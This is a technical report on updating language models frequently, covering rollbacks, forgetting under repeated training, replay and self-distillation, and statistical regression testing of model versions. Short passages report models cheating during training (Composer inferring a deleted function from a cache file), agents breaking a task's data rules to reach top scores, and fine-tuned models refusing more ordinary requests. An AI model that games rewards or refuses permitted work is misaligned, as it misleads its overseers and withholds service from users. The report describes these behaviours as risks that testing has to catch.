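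Restoring old weights should take minutes, since it is the same operation as installing new ones. But OpenAI needed about 24 hours to roll back GPT-4o in April 2025, so copying the weights may be a small part of a rollback on a very large service. After a rollback, feedback on the withdrawn checkpoint is off-policy data for the restored one, so the provider has to discard it or train on it with care.

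### Did Grok 4.20 learn from its users every week?

Promoters of Grok 4.20 claimed in early 2026 that it improved weekly by learning from its users. If so, it would be a much stronger example than Composer, because it was a general flagship model. The news site Aigazine described a weekly cycle in which xAI (now SpaceXAI) deployed the model, collected feedback, trained on it and tested the result on some users before each release. Basenor reported that Elon Musk confirmed the weekly upgrades on 18 March.

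The public details don't establish that the weights changed every week. xAI released the first beta on 17 February and Beta 2 two weeks later, on 3 March. According to Aigazine's summary of the official release notes, Beta 2 followed instructions better, made fewer false claims about its own abilities, formatted mathematics more cleanly and handled images more reliably. New weights could explain all of these improvements, but new standing instructions could also explain some of them, and changes to the image-search software could explain others. The list doesn't connect any of the improvements to user feedback.

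Dated checkpoint names, and scores on a fixed test run with the same instructions each time, would have been much better evidence. The weekly schedule also applied to a beta that xAI expected to last only about a month.

Later Grok models arrived as separate numbered releases. EconoTimes' *Musk Says Grok 4.8 Enters Reinforcement Learning Before Limited Rollout* (2026) reported in November that Grok 4.8 had finished pre-training and would go through reinforcement learning before a limited release. This traditional sequence suggests that small weekly updates haven't replaced large releases, though it doesn't rule out such updates between them.

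### How much of the work can AI agents do?

When a model is updated frequently, people have to monitor training, investigate failures and maintain the serving software. AI agents can already do much of the monitoring. OpenAI reported in "Research acceleration: The jagged frontier" (November 2026) that its agents succeeded at 79% of tasks that involved monitoring training runs, but only 25% of tasks that involved writing code to serve models.

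This combination favours routine updates, because someone has to monitor the training in every cycle, whereas engineers write most of the serving code once and then reuse it. The low success rate on serving code is therefore more likely to delay building an update system than to slow each update. Cursor already relies on agents for part of the monitoring. While training Composer 2.5, it used them to help find cases where the model had cheated, including one where the model worked out the signature of a deleted function from a leftover cache file.

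Agents can also write serving code when the task is well defined. Jiang and colleagues had a coding agent add WeightBridge, their weight-transfer software, to an existing training system. The agent finished in under 30 minutes, and weight transfers became 20 times faster. But they had designed WeightBridge to be easy to add, and the agent didn't have to invent the transfer method.

Larger changes still take time. Musk said xAI had replaced its training and serving software with new systems in C and C++, and EconoTimes reported that he gave this as one reason Grok 4.8 took longer to develop. Smaller companies can instead pay another company to serve their models. Cassano said Cursor used Fireworks because Cursor had a limited number of engineers and preferred them to work on training.

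## What does a model forget when it is trained again and again?

Repeated training can erase or hide abilities that the new data don't use. In small models, one short run on a narrow task has erased almost all of an older ability. Mixing old examples into training usually prevents most of the damage, and having the model learn from its own answers often also helps. Routine learning would require many updates to a very large model, but published tests cover either a few updates or many tiny edits to small models.

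### Why new training damages old abilities

Each weight in a model contributes to many abilities. Training calculates a gradient, which gives the direction in which changing the weights would increase the error on the new data fastest, and then moves the weights the opposite way. Nothing in this calculation refers to older abilities. If $L_{\text{old}}$ is the error on an old task, $g_{\text{old}}$ and $g_{\text{new}}$ are the gradients for the two tasks and $\eta$ is a small step size, then

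$$L_{\text{old}}(\theta - \eta g_{\text{new}}) \approx L_{\text{old}}(\theta) - \eta\, g_{\text{old}}^\top g_{\text{new}}.$$

Training on the new task also improves the old one if their gradients point in similar directions, but if the gradients conflict, their dot product is negative and the old task's error rises. Suppose the online shop trains its assistant to store prices in whole cents. Some of the weights that make the model choose whole numbers for prices probably also affect how it stores temperatures and distances. If the training data contain only prices, nothing in training corrects the model when it starts to round temperatures.

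Researchers first described severe cases, called catastrophic forgetting, in the late 1980s. Ma, Liu and colleagues (2026), in *Why Constrained Updates Still Forget*, measure forgetting as the accuracy on an old task before training minus the accuracy afterwards:

$$F = A_{\text{old}}(\theta_0) - A_{\text{old}}(\theta_T).$$

For a sequence of $K$ tasks, let $R_{ij}$ be the accuracy on task $j$ just after the model has learned task $i$. Backward transfer is the average difference between each earlier task's final score and its score when the model had just learned it:

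$$\text{BWT} = \frac{1}{K-1}\sum_{j<K}\left(R_{Kj} - R_{jj}\right).$$

A negative value means that later training damaged earlier tasks. Ma and colleagues trained an adapter for Mistral 7B on three tasks in turn, with 32 training steps for each: sorting news by topic, judging whether film reviews were positive, and extracting information into a fixed format. The table gives accuracy in per cent, averaged over two runs.

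| Method | News, just learned | News, at the end | Reviews, just learned | Reviews, at the end | Backward transfer |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Plain fine-tuning | 82.0 | 55.5 | 95.3 | 78.1 | −21.9 |
| With 10% replay | 82.0 | 81.3 | 93.8 | 92.2 | −1.2 |

After plain fine-tuning, the model's scores fell 26.6 points on news and 17.2 on reviews, an average of 21.9. It still reached 98% on the extraction task, so a developer who tested only the newest skill would have missed the drop.

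### How much do models forget?

The largest loss in Ma and colleagues' study came from teaching Mistral to answer sentiment questions with codes, using 2,048 examples over 128 training steps. Beforehand, the model correctly answered all 23 questions on a test of its earlier abilities, mostly following a required answer format. After plain fine-tuning, its accuracy on that test fell to 5.43%, or 10 correct answers out of 184 over eight runs. With 228 old examples mixed into the training, a method called replay, accuracy was 97.83%. Replay didn't reduce accuracy on the new task, which was 93.8% with replay and 92.4% without it.

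Twenty-three questions are a small sample for such a dramatic result. Ma and colleagues also built two sets of 60 old questions and required the model to give the exact answer and stop in the right place. Accuracy fell from 100% to 3.65% with plain fine-tuning and to 73.96% with replay. The severe forgetting is therefore real, but replay protected against it less well than the first test suggests.

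Models show similar losses when they learn facts over a longer series of updates. *In-Cell Learning* taught a 1.7-billion-parameter model six batches of facts, one after another. After the five later updates, the model retained 19.3% of what it had learned from the first batch, or 84.8% when each update replayed some earlier material.

*ForgetBench* (Gu, Zhang and colleagues, 2026) tested four models with 7 or 8 billion parameters on up to 500 changes in a row, but each change was a single fact. It used knowledge editing, which calculates a targeted change to selected weights, and measured a fact's half-life, the number of later edits after which recall drops by half. With an editing method called AlphaEdit, the half-life was 39 edits on Llama 3 8B, 236 on Llama 3.1 8B and over 500 on a DeepSeek-R1 model. The DeepSeek result overstates how well the model retained the edits, because it recalled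 97.9% of earlier edits when the question had its original wording, but accuracy was 93 points lower when the question was paraphrased.

Forgetting appears milder in a much larger model. *Thomson* (Chen, Parker and colleagues, 2026) describes how the information company Thomson Reuters continued training Qwen3.5-397B, an open model with 397 billion parameters, for legal, tax and news work. In their experience, large models tend to lose particular abilities slowly and rarely collapse abruptly. Slow loss is harder to detect, so they checked the model throughout training with CapTrack, a test suite built for this purpose.

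The finished model's average score rose from 73.0 to 78.5, but coding fell from 43.9 to 39.9, factuality from 76.2 to 73.7, and a robustness score, which Chen, Parker and colleagues group with safety, from 66.7 to 60.3. They call coding the only domain with mild forgetting, which slightly understates the losses in their own results.

The two sets of results are compatible. Ma and colleagues trained a small model on one narrow task without protection, whereas the Thomson team used broad data and several safeguards and still saw some losses. Gradual loss may be the greater danger for routine learning. If a model's score on some ability fell by a tenth of a point with each update, a single test probably wouldn't detect the change, but with updates every five hours the score would fall by almost 15 points in a month.

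### Lost, or only hidden?

A model that gives a wrong answer after further training may still have the knowledge. *When Forgetting Is Not Catastrophic* (Palit, Draye and colleagues, 2026) describes earlier studies that restored lost abilities with a different prompt or brief training on a few old examples. Forgetting is called spurious when the knowledge survives but no longer appears in the model's answers.

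Some of the Mistral collapse may be of this kind. Ma and colleagues found the new task's codes in 886 of 960 answers to the old questions after plain fine-tuning, compared with 23 of 960 after replay. The model had apparently learned to answer almost everything with a code, and may still have known the right answers. The three-task sequence is harder to explain this way, because in 83 of the 85 errors on old tasks the model chose a wrong label from the correct task's set.

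Palit and colleagues showed that a model can retain facts it temporarily fails to recall. They trained a small model on invented biographies of two groups of people, A and B, whose hometowns and employers came from separate lists. They then trained it only on new people whose details came from B's lists. Recall of group A collapsed before the model had learned many of the new facts. As training continued, recall of group A partly recovered and then slowly declined. The model never saw group A again, so the knowledge must have survived the collapse.

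To explain this, they split the change in the model's internal state for each old fact $a$ into two parts:

$$h_a(t) = h_a(0) + c(t) + \varepsilon_a(t).$$

The shift $c$ is the same for all the old facts, while $\varepsilon_a$ is specific to one fact. Every new answer comes from the same lists, so early training pushes all the internal states towards those lists. The old facts remain distinct from one another, but the new answers now score higher.

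The recovery depends on normalisation, a standard step that rescales each internal state to a fixed length. A large common shift leaves less of that length for the part that distinguishes facts. Once the model starts learning individual new facts, the shift hinders that learning and further training reduces it. The specific changes keep accumulating, however, and cause lasting loss. When Palit and colleagues subtracted the common part from the model's output scores, the collapse disappeared and only the slow decline remained.

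The test was repeated on OLMo 2 1B, a language model trained on ordinary text. Old facts became inaccessible, then recovered if the new facts concerned invented people with randomly assigned details, but not if they linked real products to their manufacturers. The type of product partly predicts the type of manufacturer, so the shared shift remained useful and training did not undo it. In both cases, removing the strongest direction from the change to each weight matrix restored most of the old facts but reduced recall of the new ones.

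The lessons a service learns from its users have a lot in common, so they probably resemble the products more than the invented people. A provider therefore can't count on hidden abilities returning by themselves. Hidden abilities are cheaper to repair than lost ones, but customers still get wrong answers until the repair is made.

### Replay

Replay adds the gradient from old examples to each training step. If $\lambda$ is the weight given to the old examples, the old error changes by about

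$$-\eta\left(g_{\text{old}}^\top g_{\text{new}} + \lambda\|g_{\text{old}}\|^2\right).$$

The second term in the brackets is never negative, so it always pushes the old error down, even when the new data push it up.

Balasubramanian and Kasiviswanathan (2026), in *A Quantitative Characterization of Forgetting in Post-Training*, show why training without replay can suppress an ability that the model still has. They treat a model as a mixture that produces old behaviour with probability $\beta$ and new behaviour with probability $1-\beta$. If the two behaviours don't overlap, supervised training on new data alone minimises

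$$\log\frac{1}{1-\beta} + \text{the model's error on the new behaviour}.$$

The first term is smallest at $\beta = 0$. Even a model with a perfect copy of the old behaviour would stop producing it, because that behaviour never appears in the training data. If a share $\lambda$ of the training examples shows the old behaviour, the best value becomes $\beta = \lambda$.

Actual models need less replay than the simplified model does, probably because a real prompt shows the model which task it faces, whereas the simplified model has no prompts. In Ma and colleagues' tests, Mistral kept 84% of its old answers with about 2% of old examples in the mix, and 97% with 5%. When Ma and colleagues saved the old examples for the end of training, final accuracy was almost the same, but the error on old tasks was higher during training.

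Replay takes computing time and requires suitable data. The Thomson team trained on 200 billion tokens in one stage, and about a third were general material meant to preserve existing abilities. Chen, Parker and colleagues used a mixture from the data company DatologyAI as the replay data. In trials on smaller models, replacing public replay data with this mixture raised coding scores by 5.4 points. A service that learns from its customers would also have to keep some of their data, or make a substitute, to replay in later updates.

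Replay can do harm. When Ma and colleagues trained Mistral to judge sentiment in ordinary words, plain fine-tuning left 99.4% of the strict old answers intact, while replay left only 90.4%. For an extraction task, the figures were 97.9% and 75.2%. In one of the two extraction test sets, most of the affected answers still had the right content but not the exact form. Replay seems most useful when the new task conflicts strongly with the old ones.

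### Learning from the model's own answers

Models often forget less when trained with on-policy reinforcement learning than with supervised fine-tuning. The usual explanation is RL's Razor, a hypothesis that Idan Shenfeld and colleagues proposed in 2025. A new task has many possible solutions, and on-policy training tends to find one close to the starting model because it raises the probability of some answers the model already gives. Supervised fine-tuning can pull the model towards text it would hardly ever have written.

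According to RL's Razor, forgetting grows with the divergence between the new model and the starting model on the training task. The usual measure is the Kullback–Leibler (KL) divergence between two sets of probabilities $p$ and $q$:

$$\text{KL}(p\,\|\,q) = \sum_i p(i)\log\frac{p(i)}{q(i)}.$$

If the starting model gives each of two answers a probability of 50% and the trained model gives them 90% and 10%, the divergence from the starting model is 0.37. If the probabilities don't change, the divergence is zero.

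Xu, Ye and colleagues (2026), in *OPDArena*, tested the idea on five Qwen models with 1.5 to 8 billion parameters. They trained each on mathematics and then tested it on mathematics and seven other benchmarks, such as general knowledge and following instructions. They also measured how far the model's predictions had moved, using a symmetric relative of KL divergence. For Qwen3-8B they found:

| Training method | Mathematics score | Other scores | Shift in predictions, mathematics | Shift in predictions, other tasks |
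|---|---|---|---|---|
| Supervised fine-tuning | +16.0 | −2.8 | 0.069 | 0.030 |
| Reinforcement learning | +14.1 | +0.8 | 0.035 | 0.002 |
| Own answers, graded by the supervised model | +13.0 | −4.1 | 0.067 | 0.026 |
| Own answers, graded by the reinforcement-learned model | +14.2 | +0.8 | 0.038 | 0.003 |

Models trained with reinforcement learning improved almost as much in mathematics as those trained with supervised fine-tuning, and on average they lost nothing on other tasks. But across the models, forgetting was more consistently related to how far a model shifted on other tasks than to how far it shifted on mathematics. This makes RL's Razor less convenient for predicting forgetting, because a developer can easily measure drift on the task being trained but can't measure it on every other task.

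The third row is strong evidence that on-policy data alone don't protect a model from forgetting. In the last two rows, a fresh copy of the original model wrote its own answers and learned to match a trained model's token probabilities. When the trained model had gone through supervised fine-tuning, the copy forgot more than the trained model had.

Theory gives only conditional support to the idea that on-policy training preserves old behaviour. Balasubramanian and Kasiviswanathan find that the optimum for on-policy training keeps old behaviour at its intended share $\alpha$ instead of reducing it to zero, but their training target already includes that share. Rewards from users who ask only about new tasks would not provide such a target, so the developer would have to add one, for example by penalising movement away from the starting model.

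Reinforcement learning is also limited in what it can teach. The memorisation tests by Tan and colleagues suggest that rewards alone would be a poor way to teach a model the shop's private function names.

### Self-distillation and its limits

Self-distillation tries to combine the limited changes to the model that come with on-policy training with a more informative signal. It works like Cursor's hints for Composer 2.5. One copy of the model, the student, answers a question. Another copy, the teacher, has extra help in its context. Training moves the student's probabilities for each token of its answer towards the teacher's.

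*Self-Distillation Enables Continual Learning* (2026) introduced self-distillation fine-tuning (SDFT), a version in which the extra help is a demonstration of the task. In a test where a model was trained on three skills in sequence, the model learned and retained all three with SDFT. With ordinary supervised fine-tuning, its performance on each earlier skill dropped quickly once training moved to the next.

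Hübotter, Lübeck and colleagues (2026), in *Reinforcement Learning via Self-Distillation*, replaced the demonstration with feedback on the student's attempt, such as an error message or a successful attempt at the same problem. In their method, self-distillation policy optimisation (SDPO), the training signal for a possible token $y_t$ is

$$A_t = \log\frac{\pi_\theta(y_t \mid x, f, y_{<t})}{\pi_\theta(y_t \mid x, y_{<t})},$$

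where $x$ is the question, $f$ the feedback and $y_{<t}$ the answer so far. In one example, the question asked for a function that returns all numbers from 1 to $n$, and the model wrote code that included $n$. After the feedback "Don't include n", the teacher disagreed with the student at the mistake and hardly anywhere else. A single score for the whole answer would have blamed every token equally.

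The teacher adds little computation because it only processes text that the student has already generated. On competitive programming problems, an 8-billion-parameter Qwen model reached 48.8% with SDPO and 41.2% with GRPO, a standard reinforcement learning method based on group averages. SDPO needed a quarter as many generated answers to match GRPO's final score. SDPO closely resembles Cursor's hints, so its effect on older skills is directly relevant to products like Composer.

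Uemura and Suzuki (2026), in *Learning without Overwriting*, give a theoretical reason to expect little damage from self-distillation. They treat reasoning as a path through a network of steps. A hint mentions only the few important steps, so self-distillation changes only the weights for those steps, while supervised fine-tuning changes the weights along the whole path, including steps that other tasks use. Their proof relies on the strong assumption that separate tasks conflict only over trivial steps. They also note that leaving most of the model unchanged preserves its existing mistakes.

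Wang, Zhao and colleagues (2026), in *Denser ≠ Better*, reported a much less favourable result. They trained a model on mathematics, science, tool use and coding, in that order. SDPO learned faster at first, reaching 56.4% in mathematics and 65.7% in science, compared with 44.7% and 56.4% for GRPO. By the end of the sequence, SDPO's mathematics score had fallen to 34.4%, barely above the original model's 32.7%, and its tool-use score was 9.9%, down from the original model's 48.9%. GRPO finished above the original model in every category.

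A signal on every token also reinforces the teacher's formatting habits and errors on every token. The risk grows when the teacher changes along with the student, as it does when the developer updates the teacher's weights by

$$\theta_{\text{teacher}} \leftarrow (1-\alpha)\,\theta_{\text{teacher}} + \alpha\,\theta_{\text{student}}.$$

The student develops a quirk, the quirk passes to the teacher, and the next round of training strengthens it. With $\alpha$ at 5%, the model collapsed after the third task and stayed near zero. The scores in the previous paragraph come from a teacher that didn't change with the student, so a fixed teacher slows this process but doesn't prevent forgetting. In training on mathematics alone, replacing the teacher at intervals and freezing it in between worked better, raising the average over five benchmarks from 65.3% to 71.8%.

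Performance fell most on tasks moderately similar to the training task. After SDPO training on mathematics, accuracy on GPQA, a set of difficult science questions, fell from 62.9% to 58.7%. Performance improved on very similar tasks and did not fall on most very different ones. By the same logic, the whole-cents lesson is more likely to harm the assistant's other numerical code than its poetry.

*iSDFT* (2026) points to a related weakness in SDFT, which treats the teacher's answer as the complete solution and so favours new learning as strongly as possible. A target partway between student and teacher would favour it less. The good SDFT result and the bad SDPO result come from different tasks, teachers and sequences, so they don't show which difference was decisive. A steady, reliable teacher is the most likely explanation. In Balasubramanian and Kasiviswanathan's analysis, too, SDFT keeps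 old behaviour only if the demonstrations influence the teacher strongly enough, and live users' corrections are very different from expert demonstrations.

### Limiting which weights can change

LoRA leaves the base model's weights frozen, which should limit forgetting. Uemura and Suzuki cite a 2024 study by Biderman and colleagues in which models learning to write code forgot less with LoRA than with full fine-tuning. But a small adapter can still change behaviour a lot. Ma and colleagues used rank-16 adapters throughout, including in the run where accuracy fell to 5.43%.

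A model trained with LoRA may also forget less partly because it learns less. The Thomson team tried LoRA, a lower learning rate and shorter training. Chen, Parker and colleagues report that each reduced the loss of general ability but weakened learning of the new domain by a similar amount. The clearest advantage of an adapter is that the developer can remove it and recover the base model exactly, though this also removes what the model learned from the new training.

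Other methods let training proceed but block steps that would hurt old tasks. Gradient projection calculates the gradient $h$ of the error on old tasks and removes any part of a training step $u$ that would increase that error, so that $h^\top u \le 0$. An example from Ma and colleagues shows how this can fail. Suppose that a model has two weights and that its old error is half the squared distance from $(0,0)$. At $(1,0)$, the gradient points directly away from $(0,0)$. A sideways step to $(1,0.1)$ satisfies the constraint but moves the model slightly further from $(0,0)$, which raises the old error by 1%. After eight such steps with the same stored gradient, the model is at $(1,0.8)$ and the error has risen by 64%. Recalculating the gradient before each step would reduce the rise to about 8%.

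In their experiments, all 8,192 training steps across 64 runs on two models satisfied the constraint, but Mistral kept only about 4% of its old answers. Adam, the usual training algorithm, averages and rescales gradients before it updates the weights. In a later experiment, correcting the gradient before Adam processed it preserved 97.8% of the old answers, while correcting the update Adam produced preserved 7.1%. Even with the first method, retention fell to 29.9% after 16 steps before recovering, and it was only 54.6% on the stricter tests. A provider that shipped checkpoints frequently could release one during such a drop.

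CLoRA and OPLoRA protect selected directions in the original weights. In the three-task sequence, OPLoRA kept those directions intact almost to the limit of numerical precision, yet accuracy on film reviews still fell from 93.0% to 70.3%. The model had learned to judge reviews in a later update, so protecting the original weights did not preserve that skill. Each update adds more to protect. Replay protected accuracy on both film reviews and news. CLoRA largely preserved accuracy on film reviews, but accuracy on news fell from 82.8% to 50.0%, lower than with plain fine-tuning.

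Sparse memory fine-tuning requires a model with memory layers, which contain a large table of entries. Each token reads only a few of them. In *Continual Learning via Sparse Memory Finetuning* (2025), Jessy Lin and colleagues updated only the entries that the new text used heavily and that ordinary text rarely used. After the model had learned new facts, its score on an older question-answering test fell by 11%, compared with 71% for LoRA and 89% for full fine-tuning. The result is promising, but the developer has to build memory layers into the model, and the large models in this report's examples have no published versions with them.

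The Thomson team had the most success with a simpler method that changes every weight and then partly reverses the change. They averaged the weights from before and after a training stage:

$$\theta_{\text{merged}} = (1-w)\,\theta_{\text{before}} + w\,\theta_{\text{after}}.$$

A suitable $w$ recovered most of the general ability lost during the stage. Training hard and then keeping a small share of the change gave better results on both the new domain and general ability than training gently from the start. Finding a good $w$ means testing several mixtures, which adds work to every update.

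### Long sequences and clean restarts

At the rate of Composer's cycle, a model would be updated 146 times a month. The training sequences in these experiments have three to six stages and use models with at most 8 billion parameters. ForgetBench reaches 500 edits, but each edit changes only a single fact, and Gu and colleagues stopped there because most combinations of model and method had already deteriorated badly. The Thomson model is large enough to be relevant, but it went through one development process with several stages, not a long series of updates.

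Long sequences of updates can also reduce a model's ability to learn. *In-Cell Learning* updated an 8-billion-parameter model six times, using replay and periodically consolidating the changes. At the end, the model retained at least 92.8% of its original recall of every earlier batch. But it had learned 76% of the first batch when that batch was new, and only 38% of the sixth. The method confines each weight to a narrow range, which may explain part of the decline. A service with the same problem could pass every test for forgetting while its model learned less and less from updates.

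A developer can avoid both kinds of accumulated damage by returning to the original weights for each update and training on everything collected so far. In another *In-Cell Learning* experiment, a model that learned 3,000 facts at once recalled 61.2% of them. Learning them in sequence reduced recall to 31.0% with replay and roughly 12% without it.

The price is that the developer trains on the same data repeatedly. If each week brings one batch of data, the tenth restart has to process ten batches. Over a year of weekly updates, restarts process

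$$1 + 2 + \cdots + 52 = \frac{52 \times 53}{2} = 1{,}378$$

batches, compared with 52 for continuing from the latest weights, or 26.5 times as many.

Thomson's final training run, which took three weeks and cost under $450,000, gives a rough idea of the cost of regular retraining. Repeating it every week would cost up to $23 million a year, which a large AI company could afford, and three runs would always be in progress. Repeating it every five hours would require about 100 simultaneous runs, and each new model would still be three weeks out of date when finished.

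Restarts also lose some of the benefit of on-policy training. As after a rollback, users' feedback is off-policy, because they reacted to answers from different weights. The developer can repeat simulated tasks with the new weights, but can't ask thousands of users to repeat a week of interactions.

A mixed schedule, in which the provider chains small updates for a while and then rebuilds from a clean base, is more practical. The natural time to rebuild is when a new base model arrives, since replacing the old weights also removes their accumulated damage. If a new base arrived every six months, a model would need to withstand 26 weekly updates, or about 880 updates at Composer's pace.

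## How can a developer tell whether an update has made the model worse?

The most reliable method is to give the old and new versions the same questions and compare their answers one by one. A few thousand questions are enough to detect a one-point drop in accuracy. Smaller losses that build up over many updates are much harder to detect, and so are faults that affect only one customer's variant.

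### Answers that flip

In ordinary software, a regression test runs a program on saved examples and fails if any result changes. A language model can fail such a test without any update. Kübler, Budhathoki and colleagues (2026), in *When LLMs get significantly worse*, ran Llama 3.1 8B twice with the same command on 25,282 benchmark questions, and 1.3% of the answers switched between right and wrong. Using different serving software or hardware raised this to as much as 2.8%. GPUs round the results of their calculations, and the rounding depends on the order of the additions, which can vary with the hardware and the other requests in the batch.

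Accuracy moved by less than 0.15 points in these reruns because almost as many answers flipped from wrong to right as from right to wrong. After a real update, the same cancelling can hide new errors. Suppose the old and new versions each answer 800 of 1,000 questions correctly, but 40 of the new version's correct answers are to questions the old version got wrong. The new version must then also have got 40 questions wrong that the old version answered correctly, even though accuracy hasn't changed.

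Sheng and Lu (2026), in *No Universal Signal Predicts Sample-Level LLM Regression under Version Updates*, call each such loss a negative flip and measure the rate

$$\text{NFR} = P(\text{new version wrong} \mid \text{old version right}),$$

which is 40/800, or 5%, in this example. They compared successive releases of open models with 7 to 9 billion parameters. On HumanEval, a set of programming problems, each new version failed 10 to 17 of the problems its predecessor had solved, which was at least 8% of them. Qwen2.5 correctly named the blue whale as the loudest animal on Earth, while its successor Qwen3 chose the howler monkey. These were full releases, and a small update would probably flip fewer answers.

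Sheng and Lu also looked for warning signs that a provider could check while the model is answering. The new model's confidence was the best predictor of negative flips on multiple-choice questions and simpler mathematics. On harder mathematics and code, the change in token probabilities between versions was more often useful. A provider could send risky requests back to the old version, but it would have to keep both versions running.

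### How many questions does it take?

Only the questions that one version gets right and the other gets wrong help show which version is better. Let $b$ be the number that only the old version answers correctly, and $c$ the number that only the new version does. If the versions are equally good, each of these questions is like a fair coin toss. Suppose that on a test of 5,000 questions $b$ is 140 and $c$ is 100, so accuracy has fallen by 0.8 percentage points. In 240 fair coin tosses, 140 or more heads come up only about 0.6% of the time, so chance is an unlikely explanation for the drop.

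Kübler and colleagues recommend this method, a form of McNemar's test from 1947, and tried it on compressed models. Storing the KV cache at lower precision flipped 9.0% of the 8B model's answers and lowered its accuracy by 0.79 points, a drop the test detected. A lower-precision version of the weights flipped almost as many answers, 8.7%, but didn't reduce accuracy. A developer therefore has to check whether more answers flipped from right to wrong than from wrong to right, as well as how many flipped.

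Kotawala (2026), in *Resolution Diagnostics for Paired LLM Evaluation*, gives a formula for the number of questions needed to detect a drop of $\delta$:

$$N = \frac{(z_{1-\alpha/2} + z_{1-\beta})^2\,\sigma^2}{\delta^2}.$$

The two $z$ values set the risks of a false alarm and of a missed drop. For 95% confidence and an 80% chance of detecting a real drop (80% power), they add up to 2.80. If the versions answer separate sets of questions, $\sigma^2 = p_1(1-p_1) + p_2(1-p_2)$, where $p_1$ and $p_2$ are their accuracies. If they answer the same questions, $\sigma^2 = \psi - \delta^2$, where $\psi$ is the share of questions that exactly one version gets right. For a model that starts at 80% accuracy, the formula gives these numbers of questions per version:

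| Drop to detect | Separate questions | Same questions, 10% disagreement | Same questions, 5% disagreement | Same questions, 2% disagreement |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 2 points | 6,500 | 2,000 | 970 | 390 |
| 1 point | 25,600 | 7,800 | 3,900 | 1,600 |
| 0.2 points | 630,000 | 196,000 | 98,000 | 39,000 |

Testing both versions of a model on the same questions reduces the work of detecting a one-point drop more than sixfold if the versions disagree on 5% of the questions. In Kotawala's comparisons of different models on a public leaderboard, the median reduction was 2.15-fold. Successive checkpoints of one model should agree more often than different models do, which makes the reduction larger. But the reruns by Kübler and colleagues suggest that disagreement will rarely fall much below 2%, even if an update does nothing.

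The formula also assumes that the questions are independent. Kotawala examined the top ten models on MMLU-Pro, a knowledge test with 12,032 questions, and found it too small to separate four of the nine pairs of models next to each other in the ranking to this standard. Allowing for similarities between questions on the same subject raised the number of inseparable pairs to six.

A developer can save time by removing questions that never flip from the test. Kübler and colleagues ran MMLU-Pro ten times with some randomness in the answers, and 5,604 questions never flipped. Without those questions, the test still caught more than 85% of the flips in two compressed models. This shortcut is riskier after retraining, because forgetting can destroy an ability that had always worked, as it did in the Mistral experiments. The small errors added by compression mainly affect questions where the model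 was already unsure.

### False alarms and slow decline

If a developer ships five updates a day and checks 100 measures each time, with a 5% chance of a false alarm on each measure, it will get about 25 false alarms a day. Staff would soon stop investigating them. Dividing the 5% risk among the 100 measures, so that each has a 0.05% chance of a false alarm, reduces this to about one every four days, but raises the number of questions needed for each measure from 3,900 to about 9,300.

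Combining measures can be more efficient. Kübler and colleagues suggest pooling the flips from all benchmarks, which works best when a model has become slightly worse at everything. Testing only the largest drop works better when only one ability has declined. An update could cause either kind of damage, so a developer has reason to run both tests.

These tests can repeatedly miss small losses that add up. A test with 3,900 questions and 5% disagreement between the old and new versions would detect a 0.2-point loss from a single update only about 8% of the time. Fifty such updates, or ten days at five a day, would lower the model's score by 10 points.

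The solution is to compare each new version with a fixed reference version as well as with the previous one. After ten updates, the model is 2 points below the reference, and 2,000 questions are enough to detect that gap even if the two versions disagree on 10% of answers. The developer should change the reference only after a thorough review, because comparisons with the new reference won't show what the model had already lost.

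### Why agents cost more to test

An agent's result can vary far more between runs than a single answer does. Bjarnason, Silva and Monperrus (2026), in *On Randomness in Agentic Evals*, collected 60,000 attempts at SWE-bench Verified, a set of 500 real software problems. They ran each combination of model, agent software and settings ten times. The best and worst runs of a combination differed by 2.2 to 6.0 points. Two runs often diverged within the first few per cent of their tokens, and these differences led to different solutions.

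*Engineering Reliable Coding Agents* (2026) cautions that this range applies to similar tasks and models, so developers need to measure the variation in their own tests. Scores on a single task can vary widely between runs. In *SaaS-Bench* (2026), a test of agents that use business software, the same model scored 0.80 on an expense claim in one run and 0.10 in another.

An unchanged average can also hide a loss of consistency. One agent that Bjarnason and colleagues tested solved 34.4% of tasks on an average attempt, but only 15.5% in all five attempts. If an update lowered only the second figure, an ordinary benchmark score would not change, but customers who run the same job every night would notice.

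*Identical Runs, Different Results* (Ariño de la Rubia and Pafka, 2026) reports that the analysis by Bjarnason and colleagues implies that detecting a two-point gain takes about 9 runs of the benchmark and detecting a one-point gain takes 36. With 500 tasks, 36 runs come to 18,000 attempts for each version. Ariño de la Rubia and Pafka studied one task in depth, in which agents improved a program that predicts flight delays. When they compared combinations of agent and model on three runs each, the weaker combination came out ahead 28 to 44% of the time.

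The cost of so many runs depends heavily on the agent software. Ariño de la Rubia and Pafka calculated that the same job on the same model cost $0.08 per run with one agent program and $1.86 with another. Most of the difference came from how much of the input the model's host could read from a cache. At these prices, 18,000 attempts would cost between $1,400 and $33,500 per update, or $7,000 to $167,000 a day for five updates. Testing thirteen updates at the higher price would cost almost as much as the final training run of Thomson, the legal model that Chen and colleagues trained for under $450,000.

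Ordinary questions are much cheaper to test. If an answer takes 2,000 tokens at Composer's $2.50 per million, 3,900 answers cost about $20. These estimates are rough, and a flight-delay task may not cost the same as a software repair. But they suggest that a large provider could afford to test one shared model thoroughly, and that agent runs would take up most of the testing budget.

A higher score can also come from breaking the rules. In 10 of 312 runs, the agents broke the flight-delay task's data rules, and those runs included the seven highest scores. An update that taught a model to break rules more often could therefore look like an improvement. Composer's deliberately broken tool calls showed that this is a danger for models that learn from rewards. A developer needs to check for rule-breaking before comparing scores.

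### Broad tests, quick tests and missed faults

Even a precise test finds only the kinds of damage it covers. *CapTrack* (Thede, Winzeck and colleagues, 2026) presents a broader suite built from 28 existing benchmarks, with 52 measures and about 19,300 test items. Some measures cover abilities such as mathematics or answering in several languages. Others cover the model's default behavior, such as answer length and when it refuses, and still others cover how reliably it follows instructions, uses tools and keeps to a format.

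Developers need a broad set of tests because an update can improve some abilities while damaging others. After an 80-billion-parameter Qwen model was trained on legal data, its score rose by 0.4% on MMLU-Pro and by 0.7% on a test of following instructions. A developer who ran only those tests would have approved the update and missed a 16.4% drop in multilingual performance. Training on legal instructions also made Gemma models much more likely to refuse requests that left out some details, and their willingness to answer fell by 54.9%.

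CapTrack is less suited to finding small losses. Its benchmarks average about 690 questions, enough to detect a drop of roughly 2.4 points if the two versions disagree on 5% of answers. Thede and colleagues run the full suite three times, which reduces random variation between runs but doesn't add questions. At the same assumed price per answer, the three runs would cost about $290, excluding long inputs and the language models that grade 14 of the measures. A developer could afford to run CapTrack on every update and add larger question sets for the model's most important abilities.

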